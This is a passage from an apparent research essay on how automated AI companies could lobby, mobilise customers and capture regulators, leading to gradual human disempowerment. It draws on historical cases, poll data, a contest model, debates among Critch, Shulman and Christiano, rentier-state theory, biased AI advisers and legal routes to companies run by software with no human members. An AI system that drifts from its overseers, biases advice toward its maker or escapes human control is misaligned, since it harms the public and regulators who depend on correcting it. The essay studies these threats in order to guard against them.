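Tobacco companies recruited smokers to defend them through a paid campaign. *Corporate practices and health* reports that the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller developed the National Smokers Alliance for Philip Morris. The alliance operated nationally from 1994 to 1999 and argued against strict regulation and higher tobacco taxes, according to *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007). SourceWatch's *National Smokers Alliance* reports that it ran full-page newspaper advertisements, sent paid canvassers, telephoned smokers, offered free phone lines and supplied letters for members to send to federal agencies. Its potential recruits were the 50 million Americans who smoked.

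Some of the anger the alliance used was genuine. When California banned smoking in bars in 1998, tavern owners across the state complained of lost business, and some customers defied the law. About a month later, Media Awareness Project's newspaper report *Behind Fuming Bar Owners Is Savvy, Well-Heeled Group* found that the owners' complaints were real but that the alliance had orchestrated much of the campaign. California kept the ban despite the campaign.

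Even people who smoked many times a day mostly left it to others to defend cigarettes, and local smokers' groups rarely achieved much. SourceWatch's *Smokers Rights Groups* quotes a complaint that about 20 people came to every monthly meeting "but nobody wants to do anything". One group's Smokers Rights Ball raised $100. Two other groups did get smoking rooms back in local hospitals.

*The Policy Dystopia Model* describes how the companies also recruited allies who didn't smoke. Tobacco growers and wholesalers already shared their interests. The companies told restaurants, hotels and petrol stations that they could lose sales. They also approached organisations that had no business reason to care about cigarettes, using arguments about freedom or fair taxes. The study identified more than 50 cases of this. An automated company could look for allies in the same way, and AI would help it find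 them by searching what thousands of organisations had published about their aims.

Patients may be a better comparison than smokers for the people in version 1c, because some patients need a company's product to stay alive. *Corporate practices and health* describes patients' organisations that drug companies founded or funded, and warns that such groups may press insurers to pay for drugs whether or not the drugs work. A patient who speaks for one of these groups can be sincere, which makes the message harder for officials to dismiss.

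#### Uber in New York

Uber could mobilize its customers through its app, without canvassers. In July 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to cap the growth of Uber and similar services while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to the app that showed customers either no cars or a 25-minute wait, next to a button for emailing the mayor and the city council. It also bought television advertisements. Within about a week, the city dropped the cap and agreed to do only the study.

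Real riders wrote the emails, and Uber didn't pay them, but the company chose the timing and told them what to fear. The proposed cap would not have removed any cars from the road. The 25-minute wait was Uber's forecast, which most customers couldn't check. The emails may not have decided the outcome, since Governor Andrew Cuomo, a rival of the mayor, had also sided with Uber.

In August 2018 the city council stopped issuing, for a year, most new licences for these services. By then the number of for-hire vehicles had risen from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, traffic was worse, and several drivers with money troubles had killed themselves. Uber campaigned again and lost. Its victory in 2015 had given it three more years to grow, and the cap left the existing cars on the road.

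#### TikTok in Washington

TikTok tried a similar appeal on 7 March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill to make its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sell the app or lose access to the US market. In an on-screen message, TikTok urged users to phone their representatives. Callers, some of them schoolchildren, overwhelmed the phone lines of several congressional offices. A House committee approved the bill that day by 50 votes to none, and President Biden signed it into law in April.

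The calls probably made things worse for TikTok. Members of Congress were worried that a foreign-owned company could influence millions of Americans, and TikTok had just shown them how quickly it could do so. An automated company might face the same problem if officials already feared that its AI could manipulate people, because a sudden wave of support would look like evidence of manipulation.

But TikTok's users kept the app. It shut down for less than a day in January 2025, after the Supreme Court upheld the law. President Trump, who had tried to ban TikTok in his first term, then repeatedly postponed enforcement until a joint venture controlled by other investors took over the US app in January 2026. Trump had said TikTok helped him with young voters. A large group of users may therefore have more influence when a politician wants their votes than when they call lawmakers.

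#### The GPT-4o protests

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users immediately protested online. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others described it as a friend and said they were grieving. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying customers. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT for good, despite more protests. The company said that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, though that was hundreds of thousands of people.

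These protests are the only campaign here that began without a company's prompting, and the users were arguing with OpenAI, not with a government. They show that some people will defend an AI system out of affection, even if they own no shares in it and could easily switch to a newer one. If a regulator had ordered the withdrawal, these users would probably have blamed the regulator, and OpenAI could have encouraged them.

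An automated company could combine these methods. Philip Morris had to pay canvassers to find smokers, and Uber showed all its riders much the same screen. A company whose AI talked to each customer every day could explain what that person would lose under a law, answer objections and help write a letter opposing it. Experiments have found that AI can persuade people to take political action, but they haven't shown how long people would keep it up.

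Companies lost in California in 1998, in New York in 2018 and in Congress in 2024, and won in New York in 2015. Since these are famous cases, we can't use them to estimate how often such campaigns succeed. The two New York fights are still a useful comparison because the company, the mayor and the type of rule were the same. The main change was that by 2018 people could see the downsides of letting the industry grow.

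### What Americans think of AI

Most Americans in 2026 were not inclined to defend the AI industry. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said this about promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

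In the Quinnipiac poll, also from September, 73 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38 per cent were very concerned. About three quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Thirty per cent wanted those companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

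Americans gave these answers while using AI more than ever, which counts against the idea that cheap or useful products automatically win a company public support. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that chatbot use had risen substantially since 2024 and that roughly a quarter of adults used chatbots daily, yet more people expected AI to harm them and society than to help. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found high hopes for AI alongside growing worry.

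But the polls are a poor guide to how people would feel about the companies in Critch's story. When they were taken, AI had not given most people anything like a free house or free food, and many feared for their jobs. A poll taken while the companies in the story were giving these things away might look very different.

### Why dislike doesn't always lead to action

Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast gains very little by giving it up alone, because the industry would carry on at the same speed and she might fall behind colleagues who still used it. She can sensibly use a chatbot every day and also support a law that slows everyone down, though her use adds to the revenue of the companies she wants to restrain.

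She may also have no party to vote for that she trusts on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party on AI, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent the Republicans. Voters also ranked AI far below most other issues in the first half of 2026, so politicians can safely disappoint people who support a law on it but will vote on something else.

People who agree that AI is a danger may want different laws. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to cause harm, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. The first group might want to punish misuse, which would do little to stop automated companies from taking over an economy. Most Americans want to slow AI's development without stopping it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). People who support a modest rule might therefore not support closing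 companies.

Support also tends to fall when pollsters mention the price. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 per cent said they would support a new data centre in their area and 28 per cent said they would oppose it. Support fell to 23 per cent if the data centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 per cent if it added $50. Pollsters rarely ask people what they would pay to slow AI. If a law against automated companies raised the price of food by a tenth, fewer than 86 per cent would probably support it.

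By July 2026, members of both parties in Congress wanted rules for AI but were still arguing about how to start, according to WYSU. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so people who benefit from automated companies could block a rule even if their critics outnumbered them.

### Local resistance to data centres

Opponents of AI have been most successful against data centres in their own communities. By October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned them (Scripps News, 2026, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*). Most states had at least one local pause by August, but governors and state lawmakers were hesitant to follow New York's statewide pause (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). New York had stopped issuing state environmental permits, for up to a year, to centres using at least 50 megawatts.

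Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that nearly all of November's 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where several towns banned data centres outright and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Ohio already had more than 200 data centres, and 71 per cent of people there supported a temporary ban on new ones. Living in a state that hosts the industry clearly didn't make them loyal to it. But these measures were on the ballot because somebody nearby had objected, so we can learn little from the results about towns that already depend on a data centre's taxes.

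It is hard to tell how much this opposition has slowed construction. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed between April and June 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Those 45 made up more than half of the large developments it began tracking in those months. It also found 843 opposition groups, in every state except Hawaii.

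The research firm SemiAnalysis found a much smaller effect. It checked each project in areas with a pause or ban and concluded that only about 2.3 of their 21 gigawatts were likely to face delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the bans didn't cover the project's site, didn't affect its permit or didn't change its timetable. The 2.3 gigawatts equal about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts that companies expected to open across the country in 2027.

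These counts can both be right. Data Center Watch includes lawsuits, petitions and council votes against particular projects, while SemiAnalysis looked only at what moratoriums would do, and left out a pause by Texas's environmental regulator. A developer that loses a fight in one town can also try another. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may move to neighbouring states with weaker protections. Countries in version 1c lose control in the same way. An automated company that could plan and negotiate in a hundred places at once would find moving between places easier than today's developers do.

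Local opposition may also be a form of bargaining. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports that many communities paused projects to review their policies and negotiate benefits. Compensation wouldn't cost the companies much. If a data centre added $5 a month to the bills of 50,000 households, the company could repay them all for $3 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of the value of a typical project counted by Data Center Watch, which was about $1.5 billion.

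Repaying the bills wouldn't win everybody over. In the Politico poll, only 37 per cent supported a local data centre before the question mentioned bills. A Gallup poll cited in The Real News' *In a divided country, U.S. residents agree on one thing* found almost 75 per cent opposed to having one near their homes. That is a much worse result for the industry, perhaps because of the wording or timing. Neither poll asked whether people would accept a data centre in exchange for free electricity, which would be closer to what happens in version 1d.

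### When would beneficiaries change sides?

People who support a company for the money have little reason to continue when the money stops. In the Politico poll, a data centre lost more than a third of its supporters if it would cost them an extra $5 a month. A cautious company would therefore probably keep paying its supporters for as long as officials could still close it. Critch's companies do roughly that, so their beneficiaries would turn against them only after officials could no longer close them.

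Critch's companies keep providing free houses partly because those that gain from the better public image subsidise the project. Thousands of real companies may not share such costs. Automated companies that compete on price would be under pressure to cut anything that didn't bring in revenue, and each would prefer the others to pay for the houses. If some of them cut the gifts too early, people would have a warning while governments could still act.

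A visible disaster could also change people's minds, but people who depended on the companies might want them repaired before they wanted them punished. In 2008, when the harm the banks had done was most obvious, Congress bailed them out because families and firms needed their savings accounts and loans. It passed tougher rules two years later. That order worked fairly well because the government could still write and enforce rules after the rescue. If automated companies supplied most of a country's food and electricity, people might support a rescue for the same good reasons, but the companies might be strong enough to refuse new rules afterwards.

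Officials would learn most about beneficiaries' loyalty to automated companies by giving them alternatives. A family with a second source of food can support a shutdown that would otherwise threaten its life, and a government with other tax revenue can afford to lose one taxpayer. Keeping these alternatives would be cheaper than rebuilding them later, but automated companies would make them look like a waste of money while they still existed.

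## Could citizens and governments use the same AI to hold their own?

A tenants' group can answer a company's lobbying brief with the same AI that wrote it, and an official can use that AI to check both documents. Cheaper lobbying therefore doesn't automatically help companies. Tullock's model, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, gives a rough idea of when it helps them.

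Suppose companies and citizens disagree about a rule. Winning is worth *V₁* to the companies, each unit of effort costs them *c₁*, and they put in *x₁* units. The citizens' figures are *V₂*, *c₂* and *x₂*. The companies choose the effort that maximises their expected winnings minus their costs:

*V₁* × *x₁*/(*x₁* + *x₂*) − *c₁x₁*

They stop when one more unit would cost as much as it added, which happens when *V₁x₂*/(*x₁* + *x₂*)² = *c₁*. The citizens stop when *V₂x₁*/(*x₁* + *x₂*)² = *c₂*. Dividing one equation by the other gives the ratio of their efforts, and from that the companies' chance of winning:

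(*V₁*/*c₁*) / (*V₁*/*c₁* + *V₂*/*c₂*)

*V* is the amount a side will fight for. It can be much less than the side stands to lose because, as Olson explained, people with small, scattered losses rarely organise. Suppose the companies fight for $100 million, while the citizens fight as if only $10 million were at stake.

| What AI changes | Companies' *V*/*c* | Citizens' *V*/*c* | Companies win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
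| Nothing (equal costs) | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| Both sides' costs fall tenfold | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |
| Only the companies' costs fall tenfold | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Citizens organise and fight for $100 million | 100 | 100 | 50% |

If AI makes effort ten times cheaper for everyone, each side spends what it spent before, gets ten times as many briefs for it, and wins as often as it did before. The companies gain only if citizens can't get AI as good as theirs or can't use it as well. Citizens would gain most from AI that helped them organise. The companies couldn't cancel this out by organising too, because they already fight for everything they have at stake. (A production web of thousands of small firms might not, so better organisation could help it as well.)

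The two sides spend more when they are evenly matched. Together they spend about $9 million when one has $100 million at stake and the other has $10 million, and $50 million when both have $100 million at stake.

### More briefs than anyone can read

The model leaves out the official who has to read the briefs. If both sides send ten times as many and she reads a random tenth, the odds stay the same. But she would probably start with the ones from people she knows. Cheap AI would then make access more valuable, and companies can buy access by hiring well-connected lobbyists.

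She could instead read the same number of pages from each side. Companies would then gain nothing by sending more, and citizens could win with one good argument. She could also have AI read everything, although lobbyists would then learn to write whatever that AI tends to pass on to her.

The model also assumes that all arguments are equally good, and it covers only one fight. Companies that win may grow and have more to defend next time. If a victory doubled their stake to $200 million, they would win the next fight 95 per cent of the time. The model also assumes that the government is neutral, though it may have its own reasons to favour one side.

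### Would governments listen to an honest adviser?

Critch's story works only if every powerful government fails to act. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the consequences of advanced AI, objected to this assumption in the comments under the post. He argued that governments regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. Few governments would need to agree, because the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced more than 40 per cent of the world's output by his figures. He thought they were rich enough to accept slower growth and still stay ahead of everyone else.

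Shulman expects AI advisers to tell governments when to act. If intent alignment works well enough that a government's own AI won't lie to it about impending human extinction, the AI will warn its leaders that unregulated companies could kill them along with everybody else. It could also help them stop a company that tried to overthrow the government. Shulman accepts that the US and China might knowingly take huge risks anyway, though he thinks they probably wouldn't. He also says the situation could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers.

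This is a good reply to the ending of version 1a, in which people recognise the danger too late. It doesn't require the companies' AI to be aligned, as long as the government's is. But the government also has to believe the warning and want to act on it. Officials had honest human advice about tobacco and climate change for decades, and companies still delayed regulation by encouraging doubt.

Shulman expects leaders to treat extinction more like nuclear war, which they have so far avoided, than like climate change. He is probably right about the last stage of the scenario, when the leaders' own lives are in obvious danger. Early on, when closing the companies would be least disruptive, the situation looks much more like climate change. An honest adviser might put the risk at 2 per cent and have to admit that the companies were making everyone richer.

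In a later interview, Shulman described how AI advisers might make doubt harder to exploit. If tests showed that certain AI systems consistently gave better advice than people, and anyone could check what they recommended, a politician who ignored them would look reckless rather than just mistaken. A politician who followed them could cite the advice to defend an unpopular decision. He gave the example of the Covid-19 pandemic, when such advisers would have told President Trump that getting vaccines out faster would improve his chances of re-election.

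In that example, what helped the president also helped the public. With lobbying, a politician's interests often conflict with the public's. A senator's AI adviser might correctly tell her that opposing a rule would win her the support of a rich super PAC. An intent-aligned adviser would protect the public only as far as she wanted it to.

Leaders might also trust an AI adviser too much. Another commenter suggested that they could see AI do well at many other tasks and wrongly assume it was equally good at judging the risk of war.

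### Can a company drift away from its own shareholders?

Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, raised a different objection in a comment on Critch's post. He asked why any company would maximise production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders, who would want the proceeds. He argued that an aligned AI chief executive would explain to the board what was going wrong. If food and oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. A company that does none of this is already misaligned. Christiano therefore sees the story as a failure of intent alignment, and better alignment as the most direct remedy.

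Critch replied that the companies might start out fairly well aligned, with each board meeting its AI chief executive regularly to correct its course. These meetings slow the company down, and rivals are skipping theirs, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI may warn that it will then make more decisions the directors dislike, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree, and Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle.

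He also prefers to think of alignment as a matter of degree. If each decision kept 99.99 per cent of what people wanted and the losses compounded, about 37 per cent would be left after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. This assumes that nobody corrects the losses, but an AI that was trying to do what its board wanted would have reason to keep correcting them.

Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. He also doubted that companies with no interest in people would outgrow the rest quickly. He estimated that if everyone else reinvested 99 per cent of their income and you reinvested 95 per cent, your share of the economy would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The fall would be about 30 per cent if wealth grew in proportion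 to the share of income reinvested.

But that result depends on people reinvesting nearly everything. By the same calculation, a family that spent half its income would end up about 100 times richer, with roughly one hundredth of its original share of the economy. It would live very well, but it could lose most of its political power in a contest where influence depends on each side's share of the effort. Christiano would probably point to taxation, since he notes that taxes already move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little, and that Critch doesn't explain what happens to those taxes in his story.

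Christiano has the better argument about extinction. Shareholders don't want to die, so companies that kill them can't be doing what they want, and Critch was willing to call those companies misaligned. But Critch explains why boards might knowingly use imperfectly aligned AI. Neither argument removes the danger that owners will use AI to lobby for them, and better alignment would only make that lobbying more reliable. This would probably leave shareholders rich and regulators weak, which is bad for everyone else but much less bad than extinction.

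Critch replied to Shulman that governments might never notice a moment to step in. He imagined two rival countries that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares more about efficiency gradually gains influence and automates companies faster. The other country does the same to keep up. Each step is too small to trigger regulation, but together the steps leave people with little control.

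This is convincing if regulators wait for accidents, but less so if a government can ask an honest AI every year how much control people have lost that year, because small losses are easy to add up. For the drift to continue, the advisers would have to miss the trend, or leaders would have to ignore it or welcome it. If every board wished the others would slow down, the boards would have a reason to lobby for a rule that bound them all, though each would probably want an exemption.

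Critch and Shulman also disagreed about the odds. Critch put the chance of such a race ending in human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, while Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment of individual AI systems would remove most of the risk. Both views are personal judgements, not calculations. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the idea, suggested looking less at particular firms than at the structure of the market, including whether it has monopolies or unions and whether regulatory capture is likely.

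### Governments that live on AI profits

Kulveit and colleagues question whether governments that no longer depended on their citizens would still want to protect them. They compare a future state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its money from a source such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Citizens who pay little tax participate less in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. If AI companies paid most of a government's taxes, it would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and more reason to keep the companies profitable.

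Taxing the companies to pay everyone an income could make this worse. If AI had taken most jobs, these payments would keep people out of poverty, but the government would no longer depend on the people it was paying. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this approach leaves people relying even more heavily on the state's goodwill.

The evidence from oil gives this argument some support. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development, describes earlier research in which governments tended to become less democratic and more corrupt after large oil and gas discoveries. Oil money gives leaders a reason to stay in office and the means to bribe voters and suppress dissent. The paper finds that governments can also become more democratic when oil production declines.

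Until the late 1960s, a few large Western companies took most of the profit from oil in non-Western countries. Governments seized much of that profit in the 1970s, and the link between oil and autocracy appeared late in that decade. This timing also suggests that the harm comes from money reaching the government, rather than just from having a rich industry in the country.

Other researchers think the link between resource wealth and political harm depends heavily on the country. Aytac and colleagues (2016) cite Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, which had great resource wealth without the harm. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* found that Guyana's huge oil discovery had not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts. Giacomo Luciani, who co-edited the 1987 book that Kulveit and colleagues cite for the idea, told Resonans for its article *How Democracy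 Slips on Oil* that the rentier model is only part of the picture, and that history, region and institutions matter equally. In the same article, the political scientist Michael Herb asked what Saudi Arabia would be like without oil, since similar states in the region without oil are often undemocratic too.

These examples answer Kulveit and colleagues less well than they seem to. Australia, Canada, Britain and the US all kept taxing their people and never lived mainly on resource revenue. Guyana began producing oil only at the end of 2019, so it is too early to know how oil will affect its democracy. Overall, the evidence suggests that oil helps autocrats stay in power more than it turns established democracies into autocracies. That is reassuring for democracies that adopt AI, but oil states still need soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders. AI might replace them as well as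 the taxpayers.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use by the token, the small unit of text that language models process. It argues that governments should pass the tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their people. It also says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are high-income countries whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies. In the usual rentier theory, such governments buy loyalty with this kind of spending. A token tax would also make the government depend on AI revenue, which is the dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Passing it early would help mainly if the law also gave citizens a claim on the money that a later government couldn't easily cancel.

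Norway has done something like this with oil by putting petroleum revenue into a fund that invests for the long-term benefit of the public. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses the fund as an example but warns that AI profits, unlike oil profits, can move between countries, so a government has to find and measure them before it can claim a share. An oil company can't move its oilfield when taxes rise. Many governments might therefore collect too little from automated companies to become rentier states, and they would have less money to spend on regulators.

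Some critics think voters can deal with these problems when they arise. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a way to hold AI agents legally liable, says humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such problems are about ten times less likely to end in catastrophe than extreme concentration of power or misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, because human leaders are often selfish and incompetent.

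The right to vote will probably last, but it could matter less, just as the British government still acts in the King's name without letting him choose its policies. Dealing with problems as they arise requires a government that will respond, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments could lose their reasons to respond. Citizens would be safer if, while the government still needs them, they settled who gets the money and who controls the police.

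### Regulators have ended races before

Critch's companies automate because their rivals do, and competition has often pushed real companies to lower their safety standards. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives examples from American clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and airlines. Companies in these industries could save money on safety because other people bore the harm. The races to lower standards ended when regulation made the companies pay for it.

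They see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Several regulators at different levels of government watched the industry, and companies knew that any of these regulators might act.

Regulation went worse with social media. Platforms competed to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators were slow to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor think one reason is that people can usually trace a crash to a faulty vehicle, but researchers still argue about what harm social media does. The companies in Critch's story would be more like social media, because for years nobody could point to a victim. Even obvious harm didn't always bring quick action. Steamboat boilers exploded for decades before Congress passed an effective safety law in 1852, after a weaker one in 1838.

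Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit harm that nobody can predict. Their suggestions include more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems, duties to report AI failures, and several regulators instead of one. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made clear that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. Regulatory capture is a diffuse harm because it happens through many small decisions.

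Whether several regulators are better than one depends on what a company needs from them. Suppose it wins 91 per cent of its fights with any one regulator. If each of five regulators can stop a project, the company gets past all of them only 62 per cent of the time. But if it needs approval from only one of the five and can choose which, it will almost always find one that agrees. Several regulators therefore protect the public only when each can enforce its own rules. Even then, a company could use one successful argument on all five, so their decisions wouldn't be fully independent.

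Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to keep control of AI, partly because they doubted it would greatly outperform trained people at some important tasks. One of these tasks was persuading people to act against their own interests. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but doesn't disprove it, because people often give to charity willingly, as they had pointed out. Their case for resilience doesn't depend on the prediction. If AI is more persuasive than they expected, officials need independent sources of information even more.

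### Advice from the companies being regulated

A government that wants an AI adviser will probably buy it from an AI company, and the adviser may then have to answer questions about regulating its maker. It might give excellent advice on pensions and floods for years and be slightly biased on this one subject. Officials would find the bias hard to detect because everything else they had checked would be right. The company might not have intended the bias, if the model had picked it up from documents the industry wrote.

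Officials could test whether an AI adviser favors the AI industry by asking it the same question about different industries. For example, they could ask about a new reporting rule for chemical companies, then change only the industry's name to AI. If the second answer put much more emphasis on the rule's cost, they would want to find out why. They could also compare models from rival companies, which would work well on questions that divide those companies, such as whether a rule should exempt smaller developers. It would work less well on whether to restrict automated companies at all, because every supplier might have the same interest. A model that the government trained and ran itself would avoid this conflict of interest, but it might be less capable.

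A supplier can also gain influence without biased advice. Some AI companies sell governments "sovereign AI", systems that are supposed to give a country control over its own technology. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares these offers to the contracts foreign oil companies once signed with governments, which left some countries with less control than they seemed to have. The comparison isn't exact, because the oil companies took something the country owned, while AI companies present themselves as bringing it something new. The paper argues that presenting the deal this way can hide what the companies take in return. A ministry that couldn't work without its supplier's system would hesitate to fine the supplier.

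*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further, claiming that AI is weakening the control that law and citizens have over every state, including democracies. Its examples include the work of Palantir, an American data company, in health, tax and defence departments. That shows how widely governments buy from such companies, but a government can rely on a supplier and still regulate it, as it does with drug companies. The danger is greatest if a department can't replace the supplier, or if the supplier's system also determines what officials see.

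*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that AI could take over officials' judgement without seizing power, by writing the first drafts and choosing which information reaches the top. Its example is Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015, software estimated welfare recipients' income by averaging their annual tax records, and produced debt notices for hundreds of thousands of people. Many of them owed nothing, but they had to prove that the software was wrong. The paper argues that this made complaining so hard that ministers didn't see how much harm the scheme was doing.

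Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and the software wasn't solely to blame. The scheme went ahead even though government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was inconsistent with the law. Better AI might have detected the problem sooner, but officials would still have had to act on the warning. Officials can partly protect themselves by reading in full a random sample of complaints that the system didn't select. This takes a few hours a week and doesn't depend on the system being accurate or unbiased.

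### Agents that speak for citizens

Some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) propose giving each person an AI representative. It would follow what companies and governments do, explain how this affects the person, and argue or bargain for them. In version 1d of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the companies secretly run news sites, and nearly everyone reads articles chosen to make the new economy look good. An AI that worked for the reader could point out what those articles omit.

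AI representatives could also make it easier for citizens to organise. In the earlier example, a rule would cost 100 million people $10 each. Each person's AI representative could read the rule in seconds and offer to pay 10 cents towards opposing it if 50 million others did the same. If enough people joined, they would raise at least $5 million. If that money cut the rule's chances of passing by five percentage points, each person would gain 50 cents on average for the 10 cents they paid. In the contest model, citizens would then be fighting for much more of what they stood to lose.

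A perfectly loyal representative might still refuse to pay. If it expected 60 million others to sign up, it could save its owner 10 cents and the owner would still get the benefit. Intent alignment doesn't solve this version of Olson's problem, because a representative that cared only about its owner's money would have the same reason as its owner to let others pay. People could tell their representatives to pay a fair share anyway. That isn't far-fetched, especially if it takes no effort, since many people vote even though a single vote almost never decides an election.

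David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that AI representatives would be enough, partly because some people would have better ones than others. He also questions whether AI diplomats could stop an arms race. Each side's diplomats might rush to make binding threats first, and a country with weaker AI might reject a complicated deal for fear of losing power later under terms it didn't fully understand.

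Duvenaud compares people to monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them, but humans make all the important decisions, and some of them care only about their own growth and security. A good advocate can do little for a client who has nothing to offer and no power to refuse. Citizens are in a stronger position than the monkeys as long as they can vote, own property and withhold their work, but automation threatens their ability to withhold work first.

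In an interview with Duvenaud, the podcaster Rob Wiblin objected that if people own all the AI, they also receive all its profit, so they aren't losing economic power. This is true of people as a whole, but most individuals own very little AI. Duvenaud thinks that even an AI perfectly aligned with its user wouldn't stop the competition between companies and between states. He also expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves and give citizens weaker ones. In the contest model, citizens would then have to spend more than their opponents for the same amount of effort.

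AI representatives would probably help most in small disputes with a clear victim. Suppose a factory's noise costs each of 2,000 households $200 a year, or $400,000 in total, and quieter machines would cost the owner $150,000 a year. A deal would leave everyone better off, but if consulting each household took $300 of somebody's time, reaching the deal would cost $600,000. AI representatives could do the same work for a few dollars per household. If the factory had a legal right to make the noise, though, the households would have to pay for the quieter machines, at $75 a year each. Because bargaining starts from the legal rights each side already has, companies would still have strong reason to lobby over those rights.

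Officials would also need to know that real people had authorised the messages their representatives sent. Ten million genuine messages could look exactly like a flood of fake ones, and after the emails about gas heaters in Southern California, a local board would be right to ask for proof.

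## What does the law let automated companies do in politics, and what limits are proposed?

US law lets an automated company do almost everything in politics that any other company may do. It can write to officials, comment on proposed rules, hire lobbyists and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it can't give money directly to federal candidates. Many of the rules on these activities are written as if a human carries them out, and some don't apply when no human does.

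### Can a company exist with no human in charge?

Most automated companies could easily meet the legal requirement for human managers. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires a corporation to have at least one director, who must be a natural person. That director could be someone who approves whatever the AI recommends. Shareholders could sue a director who paid no attention at all, but they would have little reason to while the company made money.

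Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that a company could do without even that person. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can set most of its rules in a private contract called an operating agreement. Someone forms an LLC as its only member, writes an agreement that commits the company to do whatever a piece of software decides, transfers the software and some money to the company, and resigns. The LLC then has no human owner or manager, but it can still own property, sign contracts and sue.

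The founder's resignation is the doubtful step, because under a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern pointed out that the law doesn't bar an operating agreement from changing this rule, so the founder could use the agreement to waive it. She could also have two LLCs own each other, so that each always has a member.

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries. He expected the advantage of such companies over those run by people to be greatest in crime and other antisocial business. He also doubted that governments could stop them, because American states compete to register companies and rarely know who controls them, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving its registration to another.

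Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept Bayern's reading. Matthew Scherer argued in 2019 that legislatures wrote these laws for businesses with owners, and that judges would probably interpret them that way. Delaware's LLC law is also stricter than the model law, since it generally dissolves an LLC with no members unless someone arranges for a new member. A company with no people would also face practical obstacles, because the IRS requires the name of a responsible individual before it issues a tax number, and banks have to identify a person who controls a new business customer. A founder could give her own name and then leave, but the company would have problems as soon as anyone needed to reach her.

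The dispute matters little for owner-directed or unchecked lobbying, because those companies have human owners. It matters more when a company lobbies for ends that no human holds, because a company without members has nobody inside it with the authority to stop it.

#### State laws against AI personhood

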